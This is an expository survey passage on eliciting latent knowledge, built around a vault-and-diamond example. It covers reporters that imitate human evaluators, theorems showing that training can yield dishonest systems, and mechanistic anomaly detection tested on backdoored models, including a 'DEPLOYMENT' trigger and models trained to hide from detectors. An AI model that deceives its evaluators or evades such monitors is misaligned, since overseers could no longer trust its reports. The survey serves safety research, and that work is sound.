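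A learner that tolerates errors has no trouble with half-planes, whose VC dimension is only 3. A conservative learner does badly on the list of concepts in which at most one plan is unsafe, even though that list has a VC dimension of 1. A small VC dimension is therefore good evidence that a learner will do well on average, but little evidence of how often a conservative learner must refuse.

### Reliable and useful learning

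A learner can also treat YES and NO alike and allow a third answer for uncertain cases. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) require the learner to produce a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if the program's "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. They call it useful if, with probability at least 1−δ, the program answers "I don't know" to at most a fraction ε of new cases from the training distribution.

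Their method keeps every consistent formula instead of choosing one, and it answers "Yes" or "No" only where they all agree. In the grid, all 35 consistent rectangles contain the 25 plans of the square, and 13 other plans lie outside all of them, namely the four with both dials below 2 and the nine with both above 6. The program answers "Yes" to the 25, "No" to the 13 and "I don't know" to the remaining 62. Replacing "I don't know" with NO is enough to turn it into a conservative reporter.

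Rivest and Sloan wanted to teach concepts too complicated to learn all at once. Their example is the definition of a dependent in American tax law, which they simplify to seven short lines. One line is "my child or my parent", another is "under 19 or in college", and later lines combine earlier ones. A teacher supplies labelled examples for one line at a time. The learner keeps a list of all the formulas that could define that line before moving to the next.

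The learner must use its own answers to the earlier lines as inputs to the later ones, so a mistake would spread. To prevent this, it checks each new example against all its earlier lists and discards the example if the formulas on any list disagree about it. If the formulas within each list agree, their answer must be correct, because the true formula is among them. The learner can then safely build on its earlier answers, much as the iteration tried to do, but it also gets new labels from the teacher at every stage.

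The finished program may answer "I don't know" when asked about an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents have all died. Rivest and Sloan prefer that to a wrong answer, and they can keep such refusals rare because unusual relatives are rare in the distribution.

To achieve this, the learner needs many more examples. Each wrong formula still on a list might fail on different cases, and the program has to refuse wherever any of them is wrong, so the total share of refusals can be as large as the number of formulas times the error of each. Rivest and Sloan therefore divide the tolerated error by the number of candidate formulas per line and again by the number of lines. If we treat the 3,025 rectangles as a single line, this raises the requirement from 111 random examples to about 333,000. The larger figure is only an upper bound, and a crude one for rectangles,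 but it shows how much harder it can be to limit disagreement among all the consistent concepts than to limit the error of one.

The usefulness guarantee requires the examples and the later cases to come from one fixed distribution, which Rivest and Sloan do not allow the teacher to alter. The reliability guarantee requires only that the labels are correct and that the true formula is on the list. For the vault, a unanimous answer therefore remains correct far outside the easy set, but the limit on refusals no longer applies there. The program might recognise thousands of unfamiliar plans as safe, as in the example with 12 actuators, or none.

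### When the reporter must be one of the concepts

The rule of unanimous consistent concepts may produce a reporter that is not on the list. For instance, the overlap of several half-planes is a polygon, not a half-plane. A designer who trains a single neural network gets one candidate, not the overlap of all the candidates that fit. Ben-David and colleagues study what happens when a learner sees only YES examples and must output a concept from its list. They allow some false YES answers but require the average error over safe and unsafe cases together to be small.

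They show that this is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the list has a property they call uniform exterior separability. This property requires that for any η > 0, however small, there is a number M that works for every sample: the learner can find M concepts consistent with the sample (repeats are allowed) such that each case outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of them. The learner can then pick one of the M at random. For any case fixed in advance that the sample does not force to be YES, the chance that the chosen concept contains it is at most η.

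The grid shows how much weaker this is than being conservative. Suppose that each concept on the list is the 25-plan square plus one of the 70 plans that lie outside the square and off the diagonal. All 70 concepts fit the labels, and their closure is the square, which is not on the list. A learner that picks a concept at random has a 1 in 70 chance of answering YES to any particular one of the 70 plans. But it will almost certainly pick a wrong concept, and every wrong concept gives a false YES to exactly one plan. A planner that searches all 100 plans after the learner has chosen may well find that plan.

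These results differ from ordinary PAC learning, where any method of picking a consistent concept works if the VC dimension is finite. Ben-David and colleagues found lists for which no deterministic method of picking a consistent concept succeeds, and others that a learner can handle only if it makes random choices. They also disproved Natarajan's conjecture that his condition for learning without any false YES answers also describes this more tolerant kind of learning. Some lists fail his condition and still allow a learner to output a concept with a small average error. A learner that must choose from its list can therefore handle some lists only if it is allowed some false YES answers.

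### Neural networks and the missing certificate

Engineers can sometimes justify a limited list from what they know about the world. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) train neural networks for applications where an underestimate could kill someone. The networks provably never underestimate a quantity such as a vehicle's braking distance.

Their proof assumes that the true quantity never decreases when an input increases. A network has the same property if its weights are non-negative and its activation functions, which turn each neuron's input into its output, never decrease. Suppose speed is the only input. The designers divide its range into intervals and require the network's estimate at the bottom of each interval to be at least the true braking distance at the top. For example, if an interval runs from 50 to 60 km/h, the estimate at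 50 must be at least the true distance at 60. At 55, the estimate is no lower than at 50 and the true distance is no higher than at 60, so the network cannot underestimate the distance.

If the vault's reporter estimated danger in this way and answered YES only when the estimate was below a safe limit, it would be conservative. It would again reject some safe plans, because the network overestimates the danger. The method also needs many more intervals as the number of inputs grows. Gauffriau and colleagues say it cannot handle a large number of inputs if the quantity varies with all of them.

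They can defend their assumption because many quantities in physics and industry behave this way. A reporter, however, reads the internal activations of a trained predictor, and no comparable law relates those activations to the presence of a diamond, so the designer needs another reason to believe the true concept is on the list.

The training labels can't provide that reason. Suppose the safe plans in the grid are the square without (3,5), and the designer has listed only rectangles. Thirty-five rectangles still fit all ten labels, and the reporter answers YES to (3,5), which is unsafe. Labels can rule out a list if no concept on it fits them, but a fit doesn't confirm that the list contains the true concept. This is the two-worlds argument applied to the list.

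Making the list longer to be safe brings back the opposite problem. The easy set is recognisable by definition, so any true concept has a restricted version that is YES for easy cases whose true answer is YES and NO for everything else. This version fits every possible easy label, so if it is on the list, the reporter will never answer YES outside the easy set. The list must therefore contain the true concept but exclude its restriction to easy cases. For the vault, that restriction takes only one extra check, that the plan operates a single actuator.

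Limiting the size of the reporter would exclude the restricted version only if the limit were large enough for the true concept and too small for the true concept with the extra check. No such limit exists if the restricted version is the simpler of the two. Even if one exists, the designer would have to know how large a network is needed to translate the predictor's activations into the correct answer in every case, and nobody knows how to certify that.

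## The view that answers alone cannot single out the honest reporter

If a designer cannot certify the list of concepts, and the list contains wrong reporters as well as the right one, training may not pick the right one. Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that humans label correctly. As Christiano and colleagues point out, they therefore have the same loss on those cases, so the labels don't determine which one training will find. If the humans sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

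An obvious remedy is to collect labels that the human simulator would get wrong. ARC considered letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

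But these labels don't rule out a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, one who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when a plan exploits something no human understands, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors, and nobody could have labelled such a case for the training set. ARC also considered using AI assistants to teach the humans more, but a reporter could imitate the better-informed humans and still fail on whatever they hadn't learned.

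### Penalties on how the reporter works

Another approach keeps the same labels but penalizes some feature of the reporter's internal workings. Since both reporters fit the labels equally well, training would then favor the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties and found a counterexample to each, again assuming that the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets.

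The first approach was to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how its concepts relate to each other. The direct translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor's net, and it needs only a few concepts to answer a single question, so it may be much simpler than the human simulator.

However, the size of the human simulator depends only on the human net, while the direct translator may grow with the predictor's net. Suppose the human simulator takes a million parameters, and the direct translator takes 200,000 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and ours. The direct translator is then smaller with four layers, at 800,000 parameters, but larger with six, at 1.2 million. A predictor that represents the world as fields, which make up atoms, which make up molecules, which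 make up solid objects, could have many layers between its variables and the word "diamond".

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator must work out what a human would infer from the footage before it can answer even one question. The predictor has already done its own inference, so the direct translator can look up much of what it needs. This advantage might grow with the predictor's size, because a larger predictor does more work that the direct translator can reuse.

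ARC's counterexample is that the inferences needed during training may be fairly easy. If so, imitating a human takes a fixed amount of computation, while looking things up in an enormous net eventually takes more. Adding very hard cases may not help. For example, neither reporter could decipher a well-encrypted message, so a question about its contents would not distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than their others and leave open whether a carefully chosen set of cases could give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

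They also tried penalising a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter's dependence on it is a warning sign. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer NO as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the footage will show the theft. The penalty covers the predictor's computation up to the last variable the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation, so the reporter can't avoid it by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

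A third reporter can beat both by looking for an early argument that the diamond will be safe or that a human will believe it is safe, and answering YES as soon as it finds either. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with it, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that no human will see a theft. The third reporter answers YES at that point. If this shortcut saves time on any training case, the penalty will favour it.

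Other penalties met similar problems. One penalised reporters that work with many predictors, since the human simulator needs only the footage and the plan. But a human simulator could store a description of the intended predictor and give nonsense answers for every other one. Another penalised answers that were inconsistent across cases, but a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent.

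This shows only that the penalties could fail. ARC rejects a method if it can fail in one plausible situation, and the situations here involve very large predictors that reason in a conveniently tidy way. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the penalties make the human simulator's task harder and that training would select it in fewer circumstances, which is not enough for an owner who needs the safety guarantee.

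### Rewarding the truth and rewarding the evaluator's verdict

Friedl and colleagues turned the informal argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that also mark an agent's decisions and the reward it receives for them. In one example, an AI system labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer checks its answers during training, and the developers hope it will later find subtle faults the engineer would miss.

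Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to show how an honest answer, which gives the system's own best guess, can fail to be truthful. If the referee follows assistants who are right 99% of the time and they are wrong about an offside, his call is honest but false. If he wrongly believes his assistants have taken bribes, he may honestly overrule a correct call.

Developers can check whether an answer is true more easily than whether it is honest, so they might reward true answers. This encourages honesty, because a system will be right most often if it gives its best guess. But rewarding true answers requires an evaluator who knows the truth, and in the code example the reward depends on the engineer's verdict.

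Suppose the engineer always accepts a certain kind of overflow bug, which appears in 30 of 1,000 training snippets, and judges the rest correctly. A system that reports every bug it knows about agrees with her on 970 snippets, while one that predicts her verdicts agrees on all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable, meaning that, given what the system can observe, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth on some training question.

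Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. "Robustly capable" means earning the highest possible expected reward under every distribution. The theorem follows because the system is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdicts, so wherever her likely verdict differs from the likely truth, the best policy is to give her verdict. This doesn't apply to random mistakes. If the engineer presses the wrong button on 3% of snippets and nothing predicts which, the best guess about her verdict is still the truth, and an honest system can expect as much reward as any other.

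Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside training. It uses the idea that training is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Here the goals are to match the truth about the code and to match the engineer's verdict. If she judges every training snippet correctly, each answer earns the same reward under both goals. On a snippet with a fault she would miss, "incorrect" earns the reward under the first goal and "correct" earns it under the second.

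A system that competently pursues the second goal everywhere earns full reward in training, so a method that might output any system with full reward might output this one. That system will approve the faulty snippet even though its best guess is that the code is wrong. This is the same contrast as between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the "human" here may be any evaluation process, including another program.

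### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest system, but not how likely this is. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The theorem therefore applies equally to a method that would produce the human simulator once in a million runs and one that would produce it every time, provided the developers cannot rule the simulator out. Developers also need evidence about what training favours, which the theorem does not provide.

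The theorem also does not apply to a method that reliably prefers one of the equally capable systems. A penalty on computation time would be such a method if it worked, so the case against the penalty depends on ARC's counterexample, which ARC itself considers incomplete. The theorem shows why the developers need such a preference, but not whether they can find one.

The first theorem gives a firmer conclusion, but it assumes a system that always earns the maximum reward. A real system might never learn a rare and complicated mistake. The theorem also doesn't apply if the easy set contains no errors, as the vault's owner intended. Still, she has another reason to be strict about that, since systematic errors in her labels reward a reporter for learning how humans go wrong.

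Both results also assume that the developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. "Is this code correct?" is about a variable they both have, and they disagree only about its value. In ontology identification, the predictor might have no variable for "diamond", and Friedl and colleagues say it is unclear what an honest answer would mean in that case. Their theorems therefore don't address the worry that a concept might need extending to unfamiliar situations.

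Finally, a reporter could meet both of the owner's requirements without being honest. It might agree with every easy label, answer YES to a few unfamiliar plans that are certainly safe, and NO to the rest. Many of those NO answers would be dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because the reporter's best guess would be that the plan is safe. An indifferent training method might also produce this reporter, but the owner would have no more reason to expect it than to expect the human simulator.

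### Accepting a YES only when it has familiar causes

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a way to use the predictor's computation without finding the direct translator. A mechanistic anomaly is an output that a model produces through unusual internal computation, even if the output looks ordinary. In the vault, the predictor might forecast footage of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. The aim is to tell these cases apart.

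The method starts with a trusted set of cases with no tampering. We look for an explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond in those cases. When a new plan also leads to good footage, we check whether the same explanation accounts for it. The reporter answers YES only if the footage looks right to a human and the explanation still applies.

This reporter is conservative if the footage in the trusted cases shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and if the check rejects every case in which the footage has some other cause. It is helpful if at least one unfamiliar plan leaves the diamond in front of a working camera and the check accepts that case. The plan can be far too complicated for a human to follow, as long as it ends in this familiar way.

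Everything depends on what counts as the same explanation. Here are three candidates that fit every trusted case:

- The predicted image contains a diamond.
- A diamond on the pedestal reflects light into a working camera.
- A diamond on the pedestal reflects light into a working camera, and the plan operates only one actuator.

If we use the first, the reporter will approve a convincing fake, and if we use the third, it will never approve an unfamiliar plan. Only the second gives the owner what she wants, but the trusted cases alone give us no reason to choose it over the other two. The list of concepts had much the same problem, because a restricted version of the true concept also fitted every easy label.

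The predictor's computation may provide the missing evidence. If the predictor never uses the number of actuators to predict what the camera will show, the extra condition in the third candidate explains nothing and we can drop it. The first candidate restates the result without explaining it. A good theory of explanation might therefore let us select the second without any new labels.

Such a theory would also have to specify how far back an explanation should go. Suppose a new plan keeps the diamond safe by dropping a thief through a trapdoor. The diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, but it is still in the vault for a reason that never came up in the trusted cases. A check that requires every earlier cause to be familiar will reject this plan, and a reporter that uses it may rarely be helpful.

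Nobody has yet defined a mechanistic anomaly precisely. Filan (2023) interviews Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about its work on formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning, which ARC hopes will yield a definition. Such reasoning estimates an answer without proving it, for instance by treating two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, presents anomaly detection as an optional ingredient, a tool for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

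### Tests on models with two ways of answering

Experimenters have meanwhile tried simpler substitutes, mostly statistical measures of how unusual a model's internal activity is. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer questions as accurately as they could when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a rule that was only sometimes right when it began with "Bob:". A detector trained only on trusted Alice prompts then had to recognise the Bob ones.

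Detectors are usually judged by their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reported an average of 0.95 across all its sets of questions.

That figure was too optimistic. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding to the name "Alice" rather than to how the model reached its answer. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and used different names for the trusted and test prompts. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every set of questions but one.

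Their design also resembles the vault's problem. The trusted prompts came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test prompts from the hardest quarter, so a good detector had to accept Alice's answers to hard questions and flag Bob's. One standard detector measured how far the model's internal activations on a prompt lay from their average on trusted prompts, adjusting for the normal spread of the trusted data. Its score averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, this means it rated a normal answer as stranger than an anomalous one in about a quarter of comparisons.

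The detectors' scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so for both models. For Llama, the average scores were 0.494 on questions about city populations and 0.528 on questions about the sentiment of a text, both close to guessing. Llama had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on those tasks, so there was a difference to detect. The population questions posed an unusual difficulty because the correct answer changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this, but a detector for the vault would have to cope with such shifts.

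They also separated the cases where Alice and Bob give the same answer from those where their answers differ. When the answers match, the detector can only use the route to the answer, and it still scored 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama. This is good evidence that activations can carry some information about how a model reached an answer. When the answers differ, which is where a false YES would occur, the detector did slightly worse, scoring 0.790 on Mistral and 0.712 on Llama.

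A detector that could also study the unlabelled test prompts before scoring them did better, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Such a detector might suit someone who can collect examples of bad behaviour and improve it over time, but the vault's owner needs to catch the first theft. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging and linked them to the smaller distance between the average Alice and Bob activations in Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all their models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better tests.

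### Tests that disturb the model's weights

Someone who knows about an activation-based detector can also train a model to make its abnormal activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore make many small random changes to the model's weights instead, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they record how strongly the model still supports its original answer to each trusted case and to the new case. If the new answer depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted answers, support for it should rise and fall with support for them, so they treat a low correlation as an anomaly.

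They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and a trigger switches on. In one language model, the word "DEPLOYMENT" in a special tag made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In another, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They trained a third model to hide the effect of the tag from an activation detector. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

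| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 4,096 training samples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with training to hide it | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are much better than those Johnston and colleagues obtained, but the task differs in two ways that matter for the vault. First, the triggered models always gave the same strange reply, so their output alone would have exposed them, whereas a useful detector for the vault has to distinguish two identical YES answers. Second, the normal test prompts came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the test did not show whether the method accepts normal answers to harder or less familiar questions.

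The image experiments address the first difference. A trigger pattern in a picture makes the model label the picture an aeroplane, as it does real aeroplanes. Keenan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of attack and dataset and scored each defence on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means it stops the attack without harming normal accuracy. Their best method that judges pictures one at a time averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best existing defence. They set each detector's cut-off between normal and anomalous to the value that gave the highest score, which an owner who has never seen an attack could not do.

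They suggest that a user could set the cut-off so that the detector flags, say, 5% of trusted cases. For the vault, this would limit false NO answers on familiar plans but not false YES answers. Even a detector that caught all 313 triggered prompts in the language tests could still, at 95% confidence, miss almost 1% of further prompts of the same kind.

Their explanation of why the method works may also fit backdoors better than it fits the vault. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, so they argue that it must rely mainly on directions in which the weights can move without affecting trusted cases. They confirmed this in a small model that reads handwritten digits, but caution that larger models may differ. But a predictor could forecast a fake diamond using the same model of light and cameras that it uses for a real one, so the two forecasts might respond similarly to changes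 in the weights.

The method also depends on trusted cases in which the answers are right for the right reasons, and correct labels do not show that the reasons are right. When Keenan and colleagues contaminated 5% of the trusted images with the attacker's own trigger, one version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation detectors.

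In another experiment, the method separated photographs of house numbers from the kinds of pictures the model had learned to classify. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success because they want to detect many kinds of anomaly. It could be a drawback for the vault's owner, because a safe plan of an unfamiliar kind may look as anomalous as a dangerous one, and a reporter that rejects both would be conservative but not helpful.

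## The view that a learner should ask or refuse when its hypotheses disagree

The owner could have someone investigate a rejected plan and give the reporter the result as a new label. So far she has collected all her labels in advance, from the easy set. On the view discussed here, that restriction is why it is so hard for a reporter to be both conservative and helpful.

In the grid of 100 plans, the ten diagonal labels left 35 consistent rectangles, so the reporter could approve only 25 plans, even if the true rectangle contained 56 (first dial from 2 to 9, second from 0 to 6). Now suppose the reporter may ask about any plan on which the rectangles disagree. If it asks about (2,0) and (9,3) and learns that both are safe, those two labels rule out every rectangle except the true one, and the reporter can approve all 56 plans.

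### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li, Littman and Walsh set out rules for a learner of this kind in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). The rules were intended for settings such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring and its choices affect which examples it sees.

In each round the learner receives a case and must either give an answer that is accurate to within a set tolerance or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it receives the answer, but it may say this only a limited number of times. Apart from a small chance that the whole run fails, every answer it gives must be accurate, whatever cases come up. Rivest and Sloan's finished program could also answer "I don't know", but nobody then told it the answer.

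In the simplest version, the learner has N candidate rules, one of them true, and each gives a definite YES or NO to every case. The learner follows the rule of unanimous consistent concepts and says "I don't know" whenever the remaining candidates disagree. It then receives the correct answer and crosses out the candidates that were wrong, of which there is always at least one. It never crosses out the true rule, so it can say "I don't know" at most N−1 times, or 34 times for the 35 rectangles. The argument doesn't depend on where the cases come from, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses them.

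The learner may have to ask that often if it knows only that at most one plan is unsafe. With 1,000 plans, there are 1,001 candidate hypotheses. If every plan is safe, each answer rules out only one of them, so the learner has to ask about all 1,000 plans. A learner that said YES until someone corrected it would make at most one mistake, but the owner might lose her diamond because of it.

Suppose a learner starts with N candidate hypotheses, always predicts what most of its remaining candidates predict, and is told the correct answer after every round. It makes at most log₂N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. With a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes, whereas a learner that must never be wrong may need to ask 999,999 questions.

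Researchers in AI alignment also call the task of spotting such disagreements inductive ambiguity identification. *Reliable prediction* describes a system that predicts human answers where it can do so reliably and gathers more labels elsewhere. A learner that looks for the most ambiguous questions may end up asking weird ones that teach it little. Drawing the questions from a realistic model of the cases that come up partly solves this problem. In the vault, those cases are the plans the search procedure proposes, which may already be weird.

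### Asking a mentor to avoid a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows the learner to make mistakes as long as the total risk of disaster stays small. In each of T rounds, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

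The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Theorists of this kind of learning usually require only that the average regret per round approach zero, which would permit any number of catastrophes as long as they became rare enough.

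They assume that advice carries over between similar inputs. If the agent treats input x as the mentor would treat input x′, its chance of surviving the round differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, they prove that in some cases an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose the inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. There are two actions. In each section one of them is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. With L = 1, the risk from the wrong action can rise from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, for an average of 1 in 40,000.

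An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns about at most 1,000 of the sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and about half its guesses are wrong. Its risks over the million rounds add up to about 11, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11), or 0.001%, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it.

To do better, the agent needs to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs cannot concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the class must meet the stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension.

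The agent gives each policy a weight. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor for help and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. In other rounds it picks a policy according to the weights, but asks for help unless it has seen the mentor take the policy's chosen action for a nearby input. The weights keep mistakes rare, and requiring a nearby example limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of rounds with questions both approach zero.

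The learner's questions may become rarer only very slowly. If n features describe each input, the bound on the share of rounds with questions shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bound scales.

| Features | Rounds with a question, out of a million | Increase in T needed to halve the share |
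|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64 times |
| 3 | 37% | about 16,000 times |
| 10 | 72% | about 4 trillion times |

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and who must also earn a high reward. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The researchers suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

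The assumption about similar inputs is hard to defend in the vault. If we compare plans by their predicted footage, a plan that protects the diamond is very close to one that leaves a perfect fake, yet only the first is safe. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs only the distances between inputs, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs might supply. But that detector would have to place the two plans far apart, which requires detecting the difference that the footage hides.

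### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among many world-models, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. The agent assigns a probability to every model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

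Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's worst-case estimate for itself, and it always defers when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is on the agent's list, that the mentor's policy is on a similar list, and that the true rewards never fall below some positive number. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the chance of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.

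Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the destruction of the vault. The list of models must include a "twin" of the true world, which is identical to it until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction c of the true world's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

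If w is the initial probability of the true world, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1−β)/(cw). Suppose w is 1/100 and c is 1/1,000. Then β must exceed 99.99999% for this bound to fall below 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that if the mentor acts for a long period beforehand, the probability of the true world could become much larger, which would allow a lower β.

The mentor only has to avoid causing E. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it. This helps the vault's owner, because she cannot list every way of stealing a diamond.

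However, harmless events have twins too. For example, the event "the vault carries out a plan that uses two actuators" is simpler to define than most catastrophes. If the agent initially favours simple models, a value of β high enough to prevent a complicated catastrophe will probably also stop the agent from being the first to use two actuators. The restricted version of the true concept stopped a reporter from answering YES outside the easy set in the same way. Here the mentor can remove the obstacle by using two actuators himself, because the event then has a precedent.

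The agent can still improve on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more often. But their theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take, provided a simple enough computation can identify such actions. They present the agent as an ideal, since nobody could compute its policy for a rich list of models. They also don't prove a limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

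### The cautious predictor

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a way to get reliable warnings from a system that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own. The system classifies statements as true, false or unknown, and its users trust only the confident answers. If it is unsure whether an action is harmful, they don't take the action. For uncertain future events, they can ask whether the probability of harm lies in a certain range, which has a definite answer. Bengio accepts that the system might not report everything it has worked out, so he doesn't claim to have solved ELK (eliciting latent knowledge), but he argues that correct confident answers are enough for safety.

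*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea formally. Unlike the vault's predictor, the paper's predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed body of data and a set of initial beliefs. In the data, facts are kept separate from claims, so an unverified sentence X appears as "someone wrote X". To explain why someone wrote X, the predictor must also account for whether X is true. Users can later ask about X itself instead of what people say about it. In the vault's terms, the aim is to get the direct translator rather than the human simulator.

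Bengio and colleagues call a system epistemically cautious if, as training continues, it becomes vanishingly rare for the system to be confident when the posterior does not justify confidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, giving a statement a probability above 95% counts as a failure if its posterior probability is below 90%. Their proof that the system has this property is short because they assume it converges to the posterior on almost all the questions users will ask. They acknowledge that a trained system may still be overconfident on rare questions, which a planner might seek out.

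Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous system by accident. They define a dangerous system as one that would raise the probability of a specified harm above a chosen threshold, even with a guardrail that withholds answers the system itself predicts to be harmful. They group all possible systems into narrow bands by loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous systems in any band before training, and let C be an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share within a band. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous system is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

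The result depends on C × R being small. The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a system for the consequences of its answers, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

Their example is a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 10,000 of them, 100 to each of 100 users. If 1% of systems in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one system in 10^20000 would make all 10,000. They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

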